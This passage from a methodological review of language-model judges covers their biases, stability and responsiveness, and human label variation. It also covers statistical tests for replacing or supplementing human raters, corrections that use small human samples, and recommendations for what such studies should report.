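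This combination of high consistency and strong bias, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, was uncommon. Eight judges had self-agreement above 0.95 on MT-Bench, and only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias above 0.10. Several of the newest models had very little position bias. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were more biased than Claude Opus 4.6 and also less consistent, so across these judges self-agreement was a weak sign of either high or low bias.

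The bias figures are hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Suppose there are no ties and a judge picks whichever answer is shown first, in both orders, on a share f of the pairs. The first answer then wins (1 − f)/2 + f = 0.5 + f/2 of the comparisons, so the bias can be at most half the rate at which verdicts change with order. For Qwen that limit is about 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192, about twice as high. The published figure may be the gap between the two positions' win shares, or it may count ties as losses for the first answer. The share of verdicts that changed with order is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion about Qwen.

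GPT-5.4-mini had almost no overall preference for either position, but it changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed. These changes must have largely cancelled out, so the bias figure alone can miss them. Some were probably noise, because the model was less consistent even on identical prompts.

Repeating the prompts in the same order could not have revealed position bias, however many times the researchers did it.

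Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the two answers' lengths was below 0.011. This is much more favourable than the 2023 results, though it comes from a single pairwise prompt. A simple correlation also can't separate length from quality. If longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, a fair judge should favour them somewhat, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge undervalues them.

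### Noticing a change in meaning

Tests for position and length bias check that a verdict stays the same when nothing important has changed. A judge could pass all of them by giving every text the same score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a test in which a small edit changes the meaning and the verdict should change too.

The task was to judge whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The researchers took well-supported sentences and edited them in two ways. Some edits reordered clauses, changed the formatting or made the style more formal, but kept the claim the same. Others overstated the claim, for example by deleting "may" from "may improve performance" or by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins.

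They then calculated two figures for each judge:

- Stability, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the meaning.
- Responsiveness, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it.

A judge can get a perfect score on S or R without understanding the sentence, so a good score on one means little without the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

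Three annotators each compared all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. An edit counted only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't. The human check was necessary. An earlier version relied on a model to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim, and the model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more confident. Its responses identified each change but classed it as unimportant.

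Each of the seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set a cut-off for turning them into verdicts. The last column shows how often a judge gave the same grade when rerun on the same item at temperature zero.

| Judge | Stability | Responsiveness | Responsiveness to broader claims | Responsiveness to more confident claims | Same grade on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
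| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

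On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong. The first figure is high partly because the researchers chose cut-offs that kept it at 90% or above, so the second is more informative.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive judge, although it repeated its exact grade only 41% of the time. Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time but missed more than nine in ten of the changes. Part of this contrast arises because Haiku used more distinct grades, which makes an exact repeat less likely. Its verdicts after the cut-off were still stable under harmless edits. A researcher who chose the judge with the most repeatable grades would not have chosen the most responsive one.

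All seven judges were better at noticing broader claims than more confident ones, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. They changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as from "some" to "all", but only 21% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may". This would matter to anyone using a judge to check scientific summaries, because deleting a hedge is an easy way to overstate a result.

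The study doesn't show how well people would do on the same task. Its annotators saw the two sentences side by side, whereas the judges appear to have graded each sentence separately. A missing "may" is easier to spot in a direct comparison, so people grading single sentences might also score well below 1. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more responsive.

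Stability may also be lower than 0.945 for a wider range of harmless edits. The researchers dropped both edits meant to lengthen sentences without changing the claim, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the meaning stayed the same. The remaining edits therefore don't test whether padding affects the judges.

Chen and colleagues predict that majority votes and panels of judges would raise stability without improving responsiveness, but they haven't tested this. They also say in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but in the paper they list that experiment as not yet done.

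### When surface features predict the labels

Judges miss many changes in meaning yet still often agree with human labels. One possible explanation, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that a judge can match many of the labels on popular benchmarks without assessing quality. They trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, then tested them on pairs of answers not used in training. The best classifier picked the human-preferred answer in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

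RewardBench had a similar weakness. It limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge couldn't do well just by always choosing the longer answer. As a result, always choosing the shorter one was right 59.7% of the time.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench is far above 67.4%, so surface features can't account for all of it. Such features may also be relevant to quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the six models that wrote the answers. A classifier that can distinguish GPT-4's style from LLaMA-13B's will usually pick the winner without any information about the question. The classifiers did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one benchmark and tested them on another, which is consistent with this explanation.

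Whichever explanation is right, 50% is too low a baseline for agreement on these benchmarks, because a program that can't understand text would match nearly 70% of MT-Bench votes.

### Small judges with very stable scores

A small model can agree with itself far more than it agrees with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run on an ordinary computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, with the same scoring guide. A small version of GPT-2 had written the answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people also scored every answer.

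| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama 3 was a more consistent judge than Qwen2.5, but it agreed less with people and gave scores that were far too high. Its correlation with human scores was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, where Qwen2.5 reached 0.51. The two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either did with people overall, so checking them against each other would have overstated how well they agreed with people.

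Unreliable human scores can't explain these low correlations, though they might explain those for the European Court of Human Rights cases. The nine raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high, as many human raters agree far less on other tasks in this field. Tiwari describes the ratings as independent, but it would be worth repeating the experiment with other raters before relying on the exact figures.

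The results also provide little evidence about the best current judges. Both models are small and date from 2024, and they scored answers from an even weaker model. The results are most relevant to researchers who choose a local judge to save money or keep data private, and who might find a 97% repeat rate reassuring.

### When people reasonably disagree

The tests so far have treated the human majority or an answer key as correct, but some questions have no useful majority or key. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat differences between annotators as noise. Some differences are mistakes, such as slips of attention, while others arise because a text is ambiguous, the question is subjective or more than one answer is right. Plank calls the latter "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right.

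In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which one annotator may take as a yes and another as a no. Careful people also differ on whether a comment is toxic. Plank cites research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of items on whether one sentence follows from another.

Plank wrote about human annotation before judge models became common, but a consistent judge makes the problem worse. Suppose 60% of people find each of 1,000 comments toxic. A judge that always answers "toxic" agrees with the majority on every comment, but it labels all 1,000 as toxic, while a typical person would label about 600. Its output doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

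Comparing the whole distribution of answers does reveal the difference. One measure that Plank discusses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ h_k ln(h_k / j_k)

Here h_k is the share of people who choose label k and j_k is the probability that the judge gives it. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. For the 60–40 comment, a judge that answers "toxic" 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.18, and a judge that tosses a coin has a divergence of 0.02. If the judge never gives the minority's label, the divergence is infinite. The coin toss would be useless for deciding which comments to remove, so the right measure depends on whether the aim is to make a decision or to describe what people think.

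Raising the temperature wouldn't reliably restore the missing readings. It varies a model's answers according to the model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people disagree. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, gpt-oss-120b was almost certain of its verdict once it had written its reasoning, even on claims with conflicting evidence.

AlpacaFarm's flipped labels reproduce roughly how much people vary, but not the pattern of that variation. A random flip is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one, and it never represents a group of people who consistently prefer something else. The 13 simulated annotators did differ in consistent ways, and two were prompted to favour long or short answers. But most of the variation among them came from which model they used, and there is no reason to expect differences between OpenAI's models to match differences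 between people.

### When low noise is an advantage

Inconsistency is still not desirable in itself. Plank accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions on which people agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. A different answer there is usually a mistake, and a judge that makes fewer random mistakes is better.

Random noise also makes it harder to tell two systems apart. If their true win rates are w and v and a judge flips a share f of its verdicts at random, the measured difference shrinks from w − v to (1 − 2f)(w − v). Flipping 25% of verdicts halves the difference. The better system still comes out ahead on average, but a researcher needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the difference with the same confidence. AlpacaFarm flipped labels for training but not for comparing the finished models, on the grounds that uniform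 noise doesn't change how the models rank.

Dubois and colleagues also found that training on consistent labels can produce better models. They trained one model with PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and another on the deliberately noisy labels, then asked people to compare each with the reference model.

| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
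| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| None (the model before this training) | 44% |

The noisy labels made the simulation more realistic but didn't improve the model. GPT-4's steady labels improved it by about six points. The crowdworkers' labels did best, despite being much more variable than GPT-4's. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so their lead over GPT-4 is suggestive but not conclusive. A likely reason for the lead is that the crowdworkers' labels reflected the preferences of the people who judged the result.

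Tasks that mix clear questions with contested ones are the hardest to assess. A set of online comments might include explicit threats, which nearly everyone would call toxic, and sarcasm, which people disagree about. With only one label per comment, researchers can't tell whether a consistent judge has removed careless mistakes or a minority's considered view. Plank recommends publishing every annotator's labels instead of only the majority's. Having the same annotators label the comments again, as Abercrombie and colleagues propose, could also help researchers distinguish mistakes from considered views.

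## Statistical tests and study designs for replacing human raters

A researcher can replace human raters with a judge model, or keep some of the raters and use the model to supplement their ratings. To justify full replacement, the researcher must show that the model's labels are about as good as another person's would be. A model that only assists can be less accurate, because the human ratings can be used to correct its average error.

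### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures alone don't show whether a model can replace human raters, because there is no accepted threshold for how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues therefore designed a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of raters about as well as a member of that group does.

At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and so does the model. The researcher then follows these steps:

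1. Leave out one person, say Anna.
2. On each item, compare the model's label with everyone else's labels, then do the same for Anna's. For categories, the score is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the distance from the others' ratings, and the smaller distance wins.
3. Calculate A_model, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and A_Anna, the share on which she did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
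4. Use a paired t-test to check whether A_model is significantly greater than A_Anna − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people the model beat. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

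Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the others 15 times, Anna is closer 20 times and they tie 65 times. A_model is then 0.80 and A_Anna is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059 = −2.5, so the model beats Anna. With an allowance of 0.1 it is −0.8, which isn't low enough for the model to beat her. A model can therefore "beat" a person when it is slightly worse but much cheaper.

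Leaving Anna out also makes the comparison fairer than in Haldar and Hockenmaier's analysis of MT-Bench, where each person's own vote counted towards the majority they had to match. But the group's labels are still the only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority label, or the average rating on a numerical scale. A model with little noise has an advantage over any individual, and sharing the group's mistakes raises its score.

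### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with ten existing datasets. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples. Two of the models couldn't process images, so the results for the two image tasks cover only the other four.

| Dataset and task | Human raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
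| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: yes-or-no questions on climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
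| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. Results also varied within a task. On skin lesions, every model passed on features related to colour, but the models did poorly on shape.

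No model passed the test on MT-Bench, the source of the best-known evidence for replacing people with GPT-4. This doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because a test with so little data will often fail a good judge. Each expert had labelled only about 82 of the items, and each item had about two labels, so leaving one expert out usually left a single label to compare with.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped almost every model, and two models then passed the test on SummEval. Asking models to reason first made results worse in 45% of cases.

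SummEval also showed a weakness in the measure. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, while GPT-4o's had 0.54. Yet Mistral did at least as well as the left-out expert on 62% of items, compared with only 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If experts give most summaries a 5, a judge that nearly always answers 5 will usually be close to them, even if it can't identify the bad summaries. They propose a modified test for such data.

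With an allowance of 0.2, the best models usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and half of them with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150 items.

### Testing without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every item, but crowdworkers often label only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by testing whether agreement within a panel of human raters falls when the model replaces one of them.

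Their test draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these panels, replaces one label per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. It does this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds,

α_mixed − α_human + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > 0

The last term on the left is the allowance, which now depends on how much the human raters disagree instead of on what kind of raters they are. The mixed panel can lose up to 0.04 if the human alpha is 0.60, and up to 0.01 if it is 0.90.

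In simulations with known correct labels, models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the new test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. At the same false-pass rate, the new test accepted more of the good models than the alternative annotator test did.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 11 of which the older tests couldn't handle. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) if each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where the panel's agreement was 0.90 with only people and 0.61 with the best model included.

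One image dataset came with correct labels, so the test's results could be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test is weaker evidence when people barely agree. The allowance grows with disagreement, so a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. When annotators fall into two groups with different views, a model can also pass by following the larger group and ignoring the smaller one. If each annotator's group is known, a researcher can run the test within each group. Another version of the test fails models that raise agreement too much, since they may be hiding real differences of opinion.

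The test also supports replacing only one label in three. If a researcher replaced all three with calls to the same model, the resulting alpha would measure the model's self-agreement.

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) also studied partial replacement in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, using six models and ten tasks such as rating summaries of computer code. On one task, a model could replace one rater on the half of the items where it was most confident without a statistically significant change in agreement. Since each item had three ratings, this would save about a sixth of the human work. A non-significant change is weaker evidence than passing a test designed to rule out a meaningful loss.

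Ahmed and colleagues suggest screening tasks cheaply, before hiring anyone, by checking whether different models agree. Across their tasks, agreement between models correlated strongly with agreement between humans and models. Low agreement between models is a good reason to keep human raters, but high agreement is weaker evidence for replacing them, because models share errors.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

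Researchers often want only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, and don't need every verdict to be right. A small sample of human ratings can then correct the judge's average, even if the judge would fail a replacement test.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People also label a random 400 of them, and on those the judge passes 72% while the people pass 64%. The judge is therefore about 8 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate is

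70% − (72% − 64%) = 62%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why it is needed even when a judge agrees with people fairly often. A judge with 85% agreement is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, because it could score one 15 points too high and the other 15 points too low.

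The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. If 12% of the 400 answers passed only with the judge and 4% passed only with the people, the two disagreed on 16% of the answers.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on all 10,000 answers | 70% | 0.5 |
| People on 400 answers | 64% | 2.4 |
| Judge corrected with the 400 human labels | 62% | 2.0 |

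The judge's own figure has by far the smallest standard error, but that error doesn't include the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 570 human labels. If the judge's ratings correlated weakly with human ratings, the correction could add more noise than it removed. A weighted version avoids this by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain human average. Here it would give 62.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

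Another approach estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to correct its pass rate. In this example, the judge passed 94% of the answers that people passed and 33% of those that people failed. If x is the true pass rate, 0.94x + 0.33(1 − x) should equal the judge's overall pass rate of 0.70, so x is about 61%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

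The correction assumes that the human-labelled answers are a random sample. Suppose the judge is 14 points too lenient on long answers and 2 points too lenient on short ones, and half of the 10,000 answers are long. The average error is then 8 points. If 80% of the answers people choose to label are short, because these are quicker to read, the sample will show an error of only 4.4 points, and the corrected estimate will be 65.6% instead of 62%.

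Researchers can sample cases unequally if they set the selection probabilities in advance and weight the results accordingly. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) does this with a judge's scores to check whether an updated model is worse than the old one. People label only cases where the two versions disagree, and the scores help decide which of these to label. Every such case has some minimum chance of selection, so a bad judge can waste money on uninformative labels but can't invalidate the result.

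A correction is also valid only for the judge and the system that the sample covers. A judge may score one chatbot too high and another too low, so each system needs its own human labels, and so does each new version of the judge.

### How many human ratings to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this correction into a plan that a researcher can make before a study starts. In the first stage, the judge rates all N items. In the second, people rate a random subset of n. If the study would have needed n* human ratings without a judge, Kim's variance formula implies that it now needs

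n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

Here R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, which has to come from a pilot study. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, the study needs 65 human ratings when the judge rates 2,000 items and 93 when it rates only 400.

Having the judge rate more items helps less and less, because the number of human ratings, n, can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. An R² of 0.7 also requires a correlation of 0.84, higher than many judges achieve. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian essays correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, which gives an R² of 0.22 to 0.31. At best, they would reduce the number of human ratings needed from 200 to about 137.

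People can also rate a larger share of the items on which the judge is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both groups equally would take about 101. The saving is modest, at most 12.9% in Kim's comparisons.

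Kim's design treats human ratings as the truth, so it can't correct the raters' mistakes. If the pilot study overstates R², the main study will have too few human ratings.

### The limit on savings when the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Their result covers right-or-wrong scores and random samples. The largest possible saving depends on the same squared correlation as Kim's design:

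largest multiplication of human labels = 1 / (1 − R²)

If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, R² can't exceed 0.5, so the effective sample size is at most twice the number of human labels.

High agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the answers. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 mistakes by rejecting correct ones. Even then, half of the answers it rejects are correct. The R² between its verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no human labels.

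In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

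The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge with a reliable reference solution, for instance, may grade an answer correctly even if it couldn't have solved the problem. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. So judges can save the most human work on older or cheaper models, and the least on a new model that is better than any available judge. The same reasoning applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they're rating.

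### Repeated calls and panels of different models

Researchers often try to improve a judge without buying human labels, by calling it several times or combining different models. Repeated calls reduce noise but not bias. Combining different models can also reduce biases that the models don't share.

| Source of error | Same model and prompt, repeated | Same model, both answer orders | Different models | Random human sample |
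|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Reduced | Slightly reduced | Reduced | Allowed for in the standard error |
| Position bias | Remains | Mostly removed | Reduced if the models lean different ways | Corrected on average |
| One model's harshness or taste | Remains | Remains | Reduced | Corrected on average |
| Mistakes common to all the models | Remain | Remain | Remain | Corrected on average |

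The human sample corrects only the average, so individual verdicts stay as wrong as they were.

Repeated calls are more likely to be worth paying for when the judge is noisy. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a single verdict nearly always matched the majority of eight, so the extra calls added little. A judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) was much less certain. For 43% of pairs, its probability of choosing a given answer was between 0.2 and 0.8, so a single stored verdict would hide how close many of its decisions were.

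The same paper shows why a study has to account for the judge's bias before choosing which comparisons to run. The task was to find the best few systems with a limited number of comparisons. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share of top systems found only from 0.50 to 0.51 when the analysis ignored the judge's bias, but helped much more when it allowed for that bias.

Combining models or prompts has had mixed results in the replacement tests. Calderon and colleagues found that majority votes across models and prompts did no better than a single model with worked examples. Omar and colleagues found that a vote across different prompts for the same model passed in 41% of combinations, compared with 37% for a plain prompt.

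Panels of different models may be more useful than repeated calls to one model for finding doubtful cases. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently categorised 249 attempts by AI agents to write scientific software. They chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases. The other 145 went to an adjudicator, which saw each judge's anonymised labels and reasons and was told not to take a majority vote. Three calls to one model would probably have disagreed less and sent fewer doubtful cases for review. The 104 unanimous cases could still contain errors that all three models share, so it would be sensible for people to check a random sample of them too.

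### Unanimous panels in school software

MagicSchool, the school AI product in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, uses repeated calls to reduce false alarms. Each of its 21 evaluators checks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise, and sends flagged responses to analysts. The evaluators don't block anything that students see.

Most of the flags were wrong. A second judge model failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags from a six-month period. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product hadn't got worse.

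The team chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote the scoring instructions so that only clear, serious problems would fail. For example, three phrases of praise close together had been enough to flag a response as sycophantic. The new instructions require at least five, and the praise must also visibly displace the educational content. Most evaluators also now call their judge three to five times and flag a response only if every call fails it. The calls stop at the first pass, so a typical response takes little more than one call.

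The team compared the old and new systems on 2,482 artificial test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Repeated calls probably account for only a small part of the improvement. When the team raised the number of calls from one to three on three evaluators and changed nothing else, flags fell by about 40%. If every flag had been a coin toss, two more calls would have removed 75% of them, so the smaller drop suggests that the judges were making the same mistakes consistently. Five evaluators still use a single call, including the one for reading level, whose flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none. The team's records also suggest that the new instructions were the main cause.

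Requiring unanimity can also hide real failures. If each call has a 90% chance of catching a problem, five calls will all catch it only 59% of the time. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the final system caught all of them. But these examples were deliberately obvious, and some evaluators had as few as 12. Catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The study didn't measure how many moderate failures the system misses.

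The precision figures may also be too favourable. The team chose its settings using the same test cases it reported results on, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Still, the drop from 4,002 flags to 88 is far too large to be explained by the difference in checking.

The team considered panels of different models but decided that the benefit it could measure didn't justify the complexity of maintaining them. That may be reasonable for a queue that analysts review, but calling one judge five times won't catch a mistake it makes consistently.

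### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers 45 questions to answer when they use a judge model. The questions cover the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, the development of the judge, its final settings and the evidence that it works. Some concern choices that papers often leave out, such as which prompts the researchers tried and when they stopped adjusting them. These choices matter because researchers who try twenty prompts and report the one that best matches human ratings will overstate the judge's agreement with people, unless they test that prompt on new items.

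Norman and colleagues propose a shorter protocol based on their study of 21 judges:

- Report chance-corrected agreement alongside percent agreement.
- Show each pair of answers in both orders and report position bias.
- Measure self-agreement over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching switched off. (A cache returns a stored reply, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent.)
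- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
- If self-agreement exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Their results support the fourth step well, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The third step is no longer possible with several of the newest models, which don't accept a temperature setting. Researchers using these models should report that they used the default and consider more runs. It also makes sense to check position bias regardless of self-agreement, since an inconsistent judge can be biased too.

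The protocol doesn't require human labels for the researcher's own task, and good results on two public benchmarks can't replace those labels. The table combines the protocol with the most relevant questions from Chehbouni and colleagues and adds details that the studies above show are important.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, the provider and the dates of use, and whether the version changed during the study |
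| Prompt | The full text, including the scoring scale, any examples or reference answers, and the rule for extracting a verdict |
| Temperature | The value, or a statement that the provider doesn't allow one, along with the reasoning setting |
| Number of runs | Calls per item, how they were combined, and self-agreement between them |
| Order swaps | Whether each pair appeared in both orders, how many verdicts changed, and how the analysis treated those changes and ties |
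| Human overlap | How many items people also labelled, how the researcher chose them, how many people labelled each one, and how well they agreed with each other and with the judge |

Publishing each human and model verdict as well would let other researchers apply a different test or correction without collecting the labels again.
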